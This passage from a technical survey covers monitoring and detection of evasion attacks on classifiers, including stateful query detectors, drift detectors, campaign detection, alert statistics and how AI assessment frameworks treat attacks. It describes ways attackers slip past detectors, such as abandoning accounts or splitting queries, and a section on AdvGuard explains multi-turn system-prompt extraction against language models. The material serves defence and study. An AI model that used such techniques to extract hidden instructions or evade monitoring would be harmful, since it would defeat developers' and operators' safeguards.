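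The second phase examines how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the score for the original class tends to drift in one direction. Scores for harmless frames should vary without a pattern. The detector measures this with the autocorrelation $\rho_k$, which describes how closely scores $k$ places apart vary together, and combines several of these values in the Ljung–Box statistic:

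$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ is unlikely if the scores are independent.

For example, the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 fall steadily, and their autocorrelation at a gap of one is 0.4. In the order 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, the same scores have an autocorrelation of 0. Five scores are too few for a firm conclusion, so the detector waits until it has 15 similar queries. It raises an alarm if independent scores would produce a $Q$ at least this large less than 2.5% of the time.

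Lee and colleagues report per-query rates of up to 1.00 for true positives and at most 0.06 for false positives. For each of five attacks, they mixed the first 50 attack queries into 7,000 ordinary images, including 2,000 camera stills. A false-positive rate of 0.06 therefore means about 420 wrong flags alongside 50 correct ones. The 0.06 figure is an average over the five attacks on ImageNet, where the rate for the boundary attack was 0.09. The false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was zero. Blacklight's false-positive rate averaged 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on ImageNet, mostly because of the camera stills.

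The researchers separately measured the detector's accuracy on whole sequences of 50 queries. For each dataset, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones. With only 300 harmless sequences, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The extra phase delays detection. The first alarm came after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, compared with two to seven for Blacklight against most attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. Detection still needed only a few milliseconds per query and under 30 MB of memory.

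Evidence about attackers who know of the detector is limited. Lee and colleagues ran Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack against the first phase alone, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the pattern in the scores that the second phase depends on. Their version of the attack succeeded against Blacklight only 35% to 55% of the time on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, far below the rate Feng and colleagues reported, so their test of the first phase may have been weak. All the experiments used images.

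### Attackers with many accounts

Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number. An attacker who knows how their detector works can abandon each account after 50 queries, before the detector can raise an alarm. The boundary attack would then take about 295 accounts, only slightly more than the 288 it took when the attacker used each account until it was banned. Against this attack, the detector is about as effective as a limit of 50 queries per account, but it lets honest customers send as many queries as they like.

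Li and colleagues consider it common for attackers to control many accounts, so Blacklight compares each query with those from all customers. Dividing a search among accounts then doesn't help an attacker avoid detection. In a malware scanner, however, honest customers will match one another, because thousands of them may receive the same attachment or download the same installer. The service could exclude exact copies from the comparison, since an attacker learns little by resubmitting an unchanged file, but slightly different versions of popular programs would still match.

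Blacklight rejects a flagged query instead of banning its sender. An honest customer whose query is wrongly flagged therefore loses one answer rather than their account, but a rejection gives an attacker some information.

### Malware and language models

Detectors designed for images may not work well on other inputs. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful detector for malware classifiers and compares it with earlier ones. Without stateful detection, an attacker who could see only a classifier's outputs evaded it more than 70% of the time on average. The evasion rate was still above 60% in most cases with the earlier detectors, but peaked at about 18% with MalProtect.

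Language models pose a different problem because an attacker can spread one request over many messages that each look harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The attacker wants to steal information rather than evade a classifier but, as in an evasion attack, uses each answer to adjust the next query.

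AdvGuard first screens each message with a trained classifier, which blocks obvious attacks. It then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the similarity is above a threshold. Linked messages form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. Someone revising an essay can also produce a high score, so a small neural network examines the pattern of links before the system blocks the session.

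In tests where a tenth of the messages came from attackers, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. It added 33 milliseconds per message on average. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the first-stage classifier alone found 69% of attack messages. Grouping the messages raised this to 100%, and the neural network then cut false positives from 6.7% to 3.2%.

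AdvGuard analyses a group's links only once the group has 30 messages, so only the first-stage classifier protects against a shorter attack. Nayan and colleagues also tested two attacks that adjust to the model's answers and refusals. With AdvGuard, these recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with at least 73% without a defence, but neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. AdvGuard keeps a separate record for each session, and the researchers exclude attackers who divide their queries among several accounts.

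## Monitoring in production

Operators who monitor a classifier usually check whether it still works well, not whether anyone is attacking it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists data quality, drift, predictive performance and fairness among the common concerns, along with operational measures such as response time. Software does most of the detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response. There is little evidence that the methods work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production.

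In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) asked 91 practitioners about problems with systems in operation. Poor model performance was the most common, at 38%. They also cite a survey of 188 practitioners which found that most production models have no monitoring. Security teams may do better, since security and compliance made up only 1% of the 91 practitioners' business goals for machine learning.

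### Accuracy, scores and drift

Accuracy is the most direct measure of a classifier's performance, but operators can calculate it only after they learn the correct answers. Scores and features are available immediately, so operators often monitor them for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the correct answers.

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Some features can become more or less common, for example when programs start using a new system call. The proportion of malware can rise or fall. The same features can also come to mean something different, as when the classifier cannot distinguish a new malware family from harmless apps.

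An attack can succeed without causing noticeable drift. Suppose 200 adversarial files get past the cloud service's scanner in one day. They make up 0.002% of the day's 10 million files, so accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points. If the scanner normally makes 50,000 mistakes a day, that number will typically vary by about 220 through chance alone. The operator could not detect the attack from the accuracy figure, even if they knew the correct label for every file.

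Drift can also occur without an attack. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of scores in each range today, $q_i$, with the share in a reference period, $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i) \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose 90% of files normally get a low score, 8% a medium one and 2% a high one. A software company then releases a new version of a popular program, and 1.5 million of the day's files are copies of its installer, all with medium scores. The shares become 76.5%, 21.8% and 1.7%, and the index is 0.16. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1, so this harmless release would raise an alarm. If the only change had been the 200 adversarial files moving from the high range to the low one, the index would have been about 0.00000002.

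Drift and attacks are related because malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributes drift in security systems to changes in attackers' behaviour, in legitimate behaviour, or in both. A drift alarm shows that the classifier may need attention but does not identify the cause.

### How a drift detector judges one file

Some drift detectors judge individual files as well as the traffic as a whole. Transcend, which researchers proposed in 2017, checks whether a malware classifier's decision on a file rests on enough similar examples. Barbero and colleagues' successor, Transcendent, follows the same four steps:

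1. It measures how unlike earlier examples of the predicted class the new file is. This is the nonconformity score, $\alpha$. For a linear classifier such as DREBIN, the score can be based on distance from the decision boundary, so that files close to the boundary count as the least typical.
2. It compares that score with the scores $S$ of known examples of the same class, and calculates the share that are at least as untypical:

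$$p = \frac{|\{\alpha_i \in S : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}|}{|S|}.$$

3. It compares $p$ with a threshold for that class, which the operator has chosen in advance using files whose correct class is known.
4. If $p$ is below the threshold, it rejects the classifier's decision and quarantines the file. Otherwise the decision stands.

Suppose seven known benign apps lie 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.3 from the boundary, and the classifier places a new app 1.5 from it on the benign side. Five of the seven are at least as close to the boundary as the new app, so $p = 5/7$, or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector accepts the classifier's decision. For an app 0.4 from the boundary, $p$ would be $1/7$, or about 0.14, and the detector would reject the decision.

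Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent with the DREBIN classifier on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained the classifier on the first year's apps and tested it month by month on the other four years. They measured performance with F1, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They set the thresholds to maximise F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps.

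Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept the classifier's F1 above 0.8 on accepted apps for two years. With these versions, F1 on rejected apps was zero, which means the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified every rejected app, but F1 ignores correctly classified benign apps, so Transcendent may also have rejected some benign apps that the classifier would have got right.

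The new versions also made the method practical. The researchers estimated that the original Transcend would have needed 1.9 years of processor time to prepare for this experiment, because it retrains the classifier once for every training example. The fastest new version took 11.5 hours. The test was also more realistic than the original evaluation, which had joined two separate collections of apps, making the drift sudden and easy to spot.

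Transcendent rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated an average company could label by hand. That comparison depends on the size of the dataset, which averages only about 140 apps a day. A cloud service that receives 10 million files a day would quarantine 1.5 million of them at a rejection rate of 15%.

A rising rejection rate is a useful warning that the classifier is going out of date, and it gives engineers time to retrain before errors accumulate. It is less useful for detecting evasion. When nonconformity depends on distance from the decision boundary, an adversarial file far on the benign side looks like a typical benign file, so the detector accepts it.

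CADE, a detector that Yang, Guo and colleagues developed, trains a neural network to place files of the same class close together, then compares a new file's distance from the centre of each class with the usual distance for that class. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested CADE and Transcendent in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* and found that some attacks that work against a malware classifier do not work well against the drift detector.

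### Signals that point to an attack

Operators can look for more specific evidence by comparing the classifier's decision with other sources, such as sandbox results and reputation data. A sandbox runs a program in isolation and records what it does. Reputation data include how many computers have the file, when it first appeared and who signed it. If the classifier labels a program benign but the sandbox records it encrypting a folder of documents, the classifier has probably made a mistake, and the operator learns of it without waiting for a victim's report.

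Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, and reputation data can't distinguish a new build of legitimate software from new malware, because neither has a reputation yet. If each sandbox run took two minutes, testing all 10 million files would keep about 14,000 sandboxes busy all day, so an operator has to choose which files to run. Choosing only files with scores near the threshold would miss malware that the classifier confidently labels benign, so the operator should also include some files at random.

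A classifier can miss a malicious file that wasn't designed to evade it. The evidence of evasion is stronger if the missed file closely resembles one the classifier blocked and differs only by additions that do nothing when the program runs. An innocent developer has little reason to make such changes, though whoever made them may have been trying to evade another company's scanner.

Related inputs can reveal an attack even when no single one looks suspicious. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares this kind of monitoring to a limit on failed logins. An operator can use query fingerprints to find near-copies, or group files by a shared component, such as the same block of unused code in 40 otherwise different programs from unrelated senders. Popular installers and code libraries produce such groups too, so the operator needs a list of known harmless ones.

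An operator might also set up decoys that honest customers have no reason to use, such as a scanning address it never advertises or a marked copy of a scanner left where only someone looking for one to study would find it. Anyone who uses a decoy deserves attention, whatever they submit. Decoys produce few false alarms, apart from those caused by automated internet scans and curious researchers, but they reveal only the attackers who find them.

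### Labels that arrive late

Operators eventually discover many of a classifier's misses when they receive correct labels. If a scanner passes a file on Monday and analysts identify it as malware on Friday, the operator can look up Monday's score, find other customers who received the file, and search for related files that the scanner also passed.

*Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, by Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), puts the delay at less than a second for a device that can consult a reputation service online and up to days for an offline one. Previously unseen files can take longer. According to Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset*, a trained analyst can take hours to weeks to confirm a malware verdict.

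Operators cannot fill this gap by checking accepted files at random. With 50 adversarial files among 10 million, a team that labelled 80 random files a day would expect to find about one every seven years. Operators have to concentrate on files already flagged by another signal, so they learn little from the labels about attacks that no signal detects.

### Detecting a campaign

Echauz and colleagues at the security company Symantec argue that operators should look for campaigns instead of single adversarial inputs. In a campaign, attackers send enough adversarial inputs to change the statistics of the traffic. The researchers doubt that anyone can measure intent from one input, because the classifier's ordinary mistakes can look the same as those an attacker causes. They call all misclassified inputs "turbid", whatever the cause.

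They use a simple mathematical model to show how acting on single inputs can do harm. Scores $s$ are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the probability that an input is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

The classifier labels an input malicious if its score is above zero, and is right 93% of the time. A second detector flags inputs that score within about 2.6 of zero, where mistakes are most common. Reversing every flagged decision lowers accuracy to 79%, because the classifier is still right about 76% of the time in that range, so most reversals replace a right answer with a wrong one.

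This is a good argument against letting a detector overrule the classifier in ordinary traffic. It applies less to a system that sends flagged inputs to a sandbox or a person, because flagging an input the classifier got right then creates only some extra work.

During a campaign, the balance can change. The operator keeps separate histograms of the scores of malicious and benign inputs, using labels as they arrive. From these it estimates $p_c(s \mid \text{malicious})$ and $p_c(s \mid \text{benign})$, which describe how common each score is in each class while the campaign lasts, and recalculates the probability that an input is malicious:

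$$P_c(\text{malicious} \mid s) = \frac{p_c(s \mid \text{malicious})\,P(\text{malicious})}{p_c(s \mid \text{malicious})\,P(\text{malicious}) + p_c(s \mid \text{benign})\,P(\text{benign})}.$$

Suppose a scanner blocks files with scores above 0.50, and nearly all files between 0.40 and 0.45 are normally harmless. During a campaign, 300 files in that range are labeled malicious and 100 harmless. A file there is now 75% likely to be malicious, so the system starts to block the whole range. When the campaign ends, the estimated probability returns to its earlier level and the system goes back to its original rule.

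Because this method depends on labels, Echauz and colleagues also suggest treating an unusual number of scores close to the threshold as a quicker warning sign. *Machine learning adversarial campaign mitigation on a computing device* (2023), a patent on the same approach, gives 10,000 uncertain scores in a row as an example. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can avoid this warning by sending only inputs that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. The warning can also be a false alarm, since most of the borderline phishing samples that Apruzzese and colleagues studied simply differed from the training data.

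Echauz and colleagues tested their method on a neural network for scanning USB drives in industrial equipment. They started with 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files and added 1,036 adversarial ones, about half of which were clean files altered to look malicious. Recalculating the probabilities recovered part of the performance the classifier had lost. The researchers had chosen a weak classifier, which misclassified 855 of the original 4,000 files, to make the effects easier to see. Adversarial files made up about a fifth of the test set, but 50 such files in the cloud service's traffic would be five in every million, far too few to change the histograms.

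### How rare attacks overwhelm a detector

The first calculation for the cloud service assumed 1,000 adversarial files a day. Operators rarely know the real number, and a lower one makes the alerts much less reliable. Suppose there are 50, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. It produces

$$50 \times 0.9 = 45 \text{ true alerts}$$

and

$$9{,}999{,}950 \times 0.01 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ false alerts}.$$

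Only about one alert in 2,200 is real. For half of them to be real, the detector could raise no more than 45 false alarms a day, which requires a false-positive rate of

$$\frac{45}{9{,}999{,}950} \approx 0.0000045,$$

or 4.5 in a million. With 1,000 adversarial files, the same target allowed 90 in a million.

No detector described so far has demonstrated a false-positive rate as low as 4.5 in a million on live traffic. Blacklight's rate was below 0.1% in its designers' tests, but 0.1% is 1,000 in a million. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, the operator would have to test it on about 670,000 ordinary files to be 95% confident that its rate was below 4.5 in a million.

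### Combining signals

Requiring several signals to agree removes many false alarms. The effect is easiest to see with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a file is adversarial are 50 to 9,999,950, or about 1 to 200,000. An alert from the detector in the example is 90 times as likely for an adversarial file as for an ordinary one (0.9 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90. A second alert multiplies them by 90 again, provided that the two signals are independent:

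$$\frac{1}{200{,}000} \times 90 \times 90 \approx \frac{1}{25}.$$

A third independent signal brings the odds to about 3.6 to 1. Signals are independent here if a false alarm from one on an ordinary file doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. In practice, it often does. For example, a compressed installer from a small software company may trigger three signals at once because it has unusual activations, a score close to the threshold and no reputation.

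The table compares independent signals, where each added signal also fires on 1% of the remaining false alarms, with correlated signals, where it fires on 20%. For two signals, the 20% figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2.

| Signals that must agree | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| Two, independent | 41 | 1,000 | 4% |
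| Three, independent | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Two, correlated | 41 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Three, correlated | 36 | 4,000 | 0.9% |

The three correlated signals produce 400 times as many false alerts as the three independent ones. Correlation on real attacks would help slightly, because signals that catch the same attacks lose fewer of them when an alert requires all three, but it would save at most nine true alerts a day. A second signal is therefore more useful if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. A density test and feature squeezing both examine the file, whereas a sandbox observes its behaviour and an account history covers its sender.

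Requiring every signal to agree also makes evasion easier, because an attacker who suppresses one signal suppresses the alert. Multiplying the odds for each signal avoids this, since strong evidence from one signal can outweigh the absence of another. Suppose a decoy catches only 5% of adversarial files but has a false-positive rate of one in a million. A hit on the decoy multiplies the odds of an attack by 50,000, more than two alerts from the example detector combined. That hit alone makes an attack about 20% likely, so a signal can be very useful even if it misses 95% of attacks.

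Grouping related alerts also reduces the number of cases to review. If 5,000 customers receive the same installer and the detector flags every copy, the operator only needs to review the installer once. Similarly, 45 true alerts may all belong to two or three campaigns.

### From log to decision

Suppose the cloud service gives a file a score of 0.46, just under the blocking threshold of 0.50, and returns "allowed". An hour later, the sandbox reports that the program reads passwords saved in a browser. An analyst opens the log and finds 30 related files from four accounts that afternoon. The first scored 0.91, and the scores then fell step by step to 0.46.

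The analyst can find this pattern only if the service recorded the relevant data at the time. For each file, the log needs the time, the account, a hash to identify the file, a fingerprint for finding similar ones, the score, the threshold, the version of the classifier and the answer the customer received. The version matters because scores from before and after an update are not comparable. The log also needs space for information that arrives later, such as the sandbox result and the correct label.

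A record of this kind might take up a kilobyte, which comes to 10 GB a day for the whole service. Keeping the files themselves would take 10 TB a day if they averaged a megabyte, so most operators would keep only flagged files and a small random sample. Practitioners in the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues complained that logs and measurements strain storage even without such files.

Privacy limits what the operator can keep. Attachments contain contracts and medical letters, and a face-verification system receives biometric data from everyone who uses it. Storing hashes and encodings instead reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. For example, anyone with a copy of a document can calculate its ordinary hash and check whether it appears in the log, although a secret salt makes this harder. An operator that sends its logs to an outside monitoring company also has to trust that company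 with them.

Deleting records quickly protects customers, but labels can arrive after the records are gone. If it takes three weeks to confirm that a file is malicious and the service deletes its logs after one week, nobody can trace what the sender did before. One compromise is to delete raw files within days, keep the short records for a few months and restrict who can link an account to its submissions. These retention periods have to fit the time that investigations take, whatever the law requires an operator to log.

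Analysts' time also limits monitoring. Practitioners in the same survey said that alert thresholds were hard to set and that frequent alerts wore them out. Help Net Security reports that an analyst in a security centre may work through hundreds or thousands of alerts in a shift. Many alerts therefore get a minute or less, which is enough time to dismiss a known installer but not to reverse-engineer a program.

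If a team could investigate 80 files a day and picked them at random from the single detector's 100,000 alerts, it would find a real attack about once a month. With three independent signals, there would be about 46 alerts a day, and the team could examine them all. Operators can therefore set the thresholds to match the number of alerts they can investigate. They also have to decide what happens when the queue is full, because an attacker may be able to fill it with harmless files that look odd.

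AI agents could take over some of the investigation. In one demonstration described by Help Net Security, a set of agents took 46 minutes to analyse a modest program with no serious defences. At that speed, handling 100,000 alerts a day would take about 3,200 sets running continuously, so the operator would still have to reduce false alarms first.

### What each response tells the attacker

In the example, the analyst has good reason to suspect that someone is searching for an adversarial input. The operator's main options are to block the file, slow the accounts down, hold the file for review, or let everything continue while recording it.

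Blocking protects customers at once and suits cases where one missed file can do serious damage. But the attacker learns that the latest version failed, which is the information they need to guide their search. If the service also closes the four accounts within seconds, the attacker can work out which query led to detection. A wrong decision can also harm an honest customer, such as a developer who can't distribute a new program.

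Throttling, which limits how many files an account can submit, inconveniences honest customers less. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries to find a file that evades the classifier, but is allowed only 100 a day, must take ten days or use more accounts. The delay gives analysts time to examine the files. Throttling does not stop an attacker whose first submission evades the classifier.

Human review gives the most reliable answer, but it is slow, and the delay can reveal suspicion. A mail service may hold an attachment for ten minutes without anyone noticing, but a customer at a face-verification gate expects an immediate answer. Some systems can use a simpler check instead. Barbero and colleagues suggest asking the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a simple puzzle at the next login if the classifier's decision is unreliable, and demanding proof of identity only if the decision is reliable.

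Silent flagging reveals the least to the attacker, who keeps receiving ordinary answers. Meanwhile, the operator can learn which accounts belong together, what the attacker is changing, and perhaps who the target is. But waiting too long to act harms other people. For example, a file that passes the scanner may be stealing passwords on customers' computers while analysts study its author.

An operator can reduce this conflict by continuing to return "allowed" to the four suspicious accounts while blocking the file, and others with the same fingerprint, for other customers. If the file comes from an attacker, only those four accounts receive a false reassurance. If it comes from an honest developer, that developer will ship a program that the service blocks, so the operator needs to find out quickly which it is.

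Defenders can also delay their response, as Facebook's spam system does, but delay is riskier with malware. A spam message that stays up for an hour is a nuisance, but ransomware can encrypt a company's files in that time. A scanner with good evidence against a file therefore usually has to block it on other customers' computers immediately, even though the attacker may eventually notice.

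## What assessment frameworks ask about attacks

Most checklists, standards and laws on trustworthy AI mention attacks, but they differ in what an organisation has to do about them. For a security classifier, the main questions are whether the organisation must consider evasion, test for it before release, look for attacks once the classifier is deployed, and meet a measurable pass mark.

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), is a checklist that organisations use to assess their own systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on risks of all kinds. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The EU's AI Act (2024) is a law whose cybersecurity requirement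 applies to systems it classes as high-risk. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, meant to help companies meet that requirement.

The table shows the closest provision in each text. It gives only clause numbers for the draft standard, because the free public sample ends partway through the definitions, before those clauses.

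| Framework | Consider evasion | Test before release | Detect attacks in operation | Measurable pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Question names evasion | Question on red-teaming or penetration testing | No specific question | None |
| NIST framework | Text names adversarial examples | Evaluate and document security | Monitor behaviour in general | None; organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
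| EN 304 223 | Required for adversarial attacks in general | Required, but no attacks specified | Logging required, log analysis recommended | None |
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Article 15(5) names evasion | Required in general | Required "where appropriate" | Provider sets thresholds in advance |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Clause 10.3 | Clause 11.5 | Clause 10.3.3 | Clause 11.9 |

### Whether evasion counts as a threat

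The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) contains questions on seven subjects, including privacy, fairness and technical robustness. According to the document, the High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission set up in 2018, revised an earlier version after a trial with more than 350 participants.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks, under robustness, whether an organisation has considered data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. It describes evasion as "classifying the data according to the attacker's will". This description suits security classifiers because it doesn't require the attacker's change to the input to be small.

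A search for the word "adversarial" would exaggerate how much of the list is about attacks. In the question about whether low accuracy could have "critical, adversarial or damaging consequences", for example, the word evidently means "adverse".

EN 304 223 is less direct. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that they include attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Evasion is not among them, although it fits the standard's definition of an adversarial attack as an attempt to cause errors with specially crafted inputs. An organisation that used the three examples as its checklist could therefore overlook evasion, the main threat to a malware scanner.

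In the draft prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes very different and unwanted behaviour. They define model evasion as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and they set no limit on how much the input can change. A malicious program with two megabytes of harmless code added to it fits only the second definition. The draft covers both under one heading, so a company that tested only small perturbations would have addressed only part of the subject.

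### Tests before release

ALTAI's question about testing is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" Red-teaming and penetration testing can be quite different. A penetration test often looks for ways to break into a computer system, so a company could answer yes after having its servers and login pages tested, without ever trying to get a modified malicious file past its classifier. ALTAI does not ask what the testers knew, how long they tried or whether they succeeded.

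The group asks whether the organisation can tell when a system has changed enough to need a new robustness review. This matters for security classifiers because companies retrain them regularly, and an attack that failed against one version may succeed against the next.

The ETSI standard requires developers to test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and operators to test it before they deploy it. It recommends using independent testers with relevant skills and treating a major update as a new model that needs new tests. It doesn't define "major", so a company that retrains its scanner every night has to decide when to repeat the tests.

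EN 304 223 also does not specify which attacks to try. One provision requires systems to be able to withstand adversarial attacks, so an assessor could reasonably expect to see evasion tests. But the testing provisions refer only to a security assessment, so a company could argue that a conventional security test met them.

NIST's framework has a similar gap. Its Measure 2.7 calls on organisations to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems. The optional suggestions in the accompanying Playbook are more specific. They include running red-team exercises and measuring how long testers take to bypass a system's defences, which would record some of the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from academic research.

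Of the five texts, only prEN 18282 has a clause devoted to what the attacker knows. According to the contents list that CEN and CENELEC published, its section on adversarial testing also covers how to identify relevant attacks and how to design and run the tests. A test's result can depend on what the attacker knows, as it did in several of Carlini and Wagner's tests.

The section is short, however. Its clauses on choosing attacks, designing tests and attacker knowledge all begin on page 38 of the draft, and the next section, on confidentiality, begins on the same page. The clauses probably leave most of the choices to the company. That would be reasonable in a standard for every kind of AI system, but it would not ensure that two companies run comparable tests.

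### Looking for attacks in operation

Several of ALTAI's questions concern monitoring or detection that might reveal an attack. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether an organisation has:

- a process to measure and assess risks continuously
- steps to monitor accuracy, which a footnote suggests supplementing with false positives and false negatives
- a process to monitor whether the system meets its intended goals
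- continuous checks on the quality of inputs, for example for missing values or a faulty sensor
- continuous checks on the quality of outputs, for example whether scores stay within expected ranges
- a way to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users or other people

None of these questions is about attacks. In the earlier example, 200 adversarial files barely changed the cloud service's accuracy, and all of them could have been valid programs with ordinary scores. The operator could truthfully answer yes to every question without knowing about the attack.

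The questions about outputs and undesirable effects come closest to attack detection. The footnote on outputs suggests looking for anomalies and tracing them to the inputs that caused them, which could reveal a clumsy attack. But an attacker trying to evade a scanner wants its output to look ordinary. Monitoring for undesirable effects could reveal such an attack, but only after it has succeeded, for example when customers report stolen passwords.

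The list also includes a question about procedures for low-confidence results. Such procedures would catch some evasion attempts, but not a malicious file that the classifier confidently labels benign.

The group is more explicit about bias, asking whether the organisation has processes to "test and monitor for potential biases during the entire lifecycle". ALTAI's nearest question on attacks is only about measures to ensure the system's integrity, robustness and security over its lifecycle. Running an attack detector would be a good answer, but the group does not ask for attack-specific monitoring, and an organisation could also answer well by hardening the classifier before release and never looking for attacks again.

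EN 304 223 goes further, but the verbs matter. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI uses them as follows in its provisions on monitoring:

1. Operators *shall* log system and user actions, to support compliance, the investigation of incidents and the repair of vulnerabilities.
2. Operators *should* analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour.
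3. Operators and developers *should* monitor the system's internal states where this could help them deal with threats.
4. Operators and developers *should* monitor performance for changes that could affect security.

An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without reading the logs. The logs would still help an investigator after an incident, but only if someone noticed it.

The recommendation on internal states fits the probes that Anthropic and Google use. The recommendation on log analysis lists data drift and data poisoning as examples of causes, but again not evasion.

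The ETSI standard requires developers who let outside customers use a system through an API (a connection between programs) to apply controls against attacks made through it. Its example is a limit on how often customers can query the model. The stated aim is to hinder reverse engineering and poisoning. The limit would also slow an attacker who queries the model repeatedly to find adversarial inputs, but it wouldn't alert the operator to the attempt.

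The division of duties creates another difficulty for antivirus software. ETSI's definition of an operator includes any organisation that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure, so a company that installs a scanner could be responsible for the logs, while the vendor is the developer. One organisation can have both roles, and the vendor may also count as an operator if it maintains the system. If an attacker tries ten versions of a file on each of five customers, each customer has a record of only ten attempts. Someone would have to combine the records to see all 50, and the standard does not require anyone to do this.

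A separate ETSI guide, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to apply EN 304 223. The standard lists the guide among documents that may be useful but "are not required for conformance", so log analysis remains optional whatever the guide recommends.

Measure 2.4 of NIST's framework covers monitoring a system's functionality and behaviour in production, and Manage 4.1 covers plans for monitoring after deployment. Neither is specific to attacks. The Playbook suggests tracking the rate of anomalous events as one security measure. These events could include the query patterns or unusual inputs that detectors flag.

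The clearest requirement, current or upcoming, is in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. Technical solutions for high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The article lists evasion, poisoning, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

The qualification gives companies some discretion. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) might argue that detection is not appropriate for a classifier that runs on customers' devices and sends no data back. The article also doesn't specify when detection must happen, and the definition of "detect" in prEN 18282 allows detection during training, deployment or operation. But evasion happens after training, so a measure to detect real attempts has to work while the system is in use.

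CEN and CENELEC include attempted attacks in the same definition, so a stateful detector's alarm during an attacker's search would count as detection.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime once it is on the market, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements include Article 15, so evidence of attacks is relevant. But neither article explicitly requires the monitoring plan to include attack detection, and because Article 72 refers to data on performance, a provider could draw up a plan that covers accuracy and drift but not attacks. A regulator who read the two articles together would have good grounds to object to such a plan.

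### Who sets the pass mark

ALTAI has no pass mark. The High-Level Expert Group on AI intended it to encourage reflection, lets organisations skip questions or add their own, and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it is trustworthy. The group still asks for quantitative analysis or metrics when an organisation tests for fairness, but it does not ask organisations to measure how often attacks succeed.

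ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this is stricter than any percentage threshold, and few if any classifiers could meet it. Another provision states that a higher level of risk will remain despite the controls. An assessor therefore has to decide how successful attacks can be before a system fails the requirement, and two assessors could disagree about the same test results.

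ETSI planned a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether systems conform to the standard. The specification was still in development when techUK, a British trade association, described the new standard in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A common assessment method could reduce disagreement even if it set no numerical threshold.

Other frameworks leave the threshold to the organisation. NIST does not prescribe a level of acceptable risk. Under the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, developers set measurable targets for the risks they identify and document how they meet them. An assessor can check the system against these targets, but a developer can choose targets that are easy to reach.

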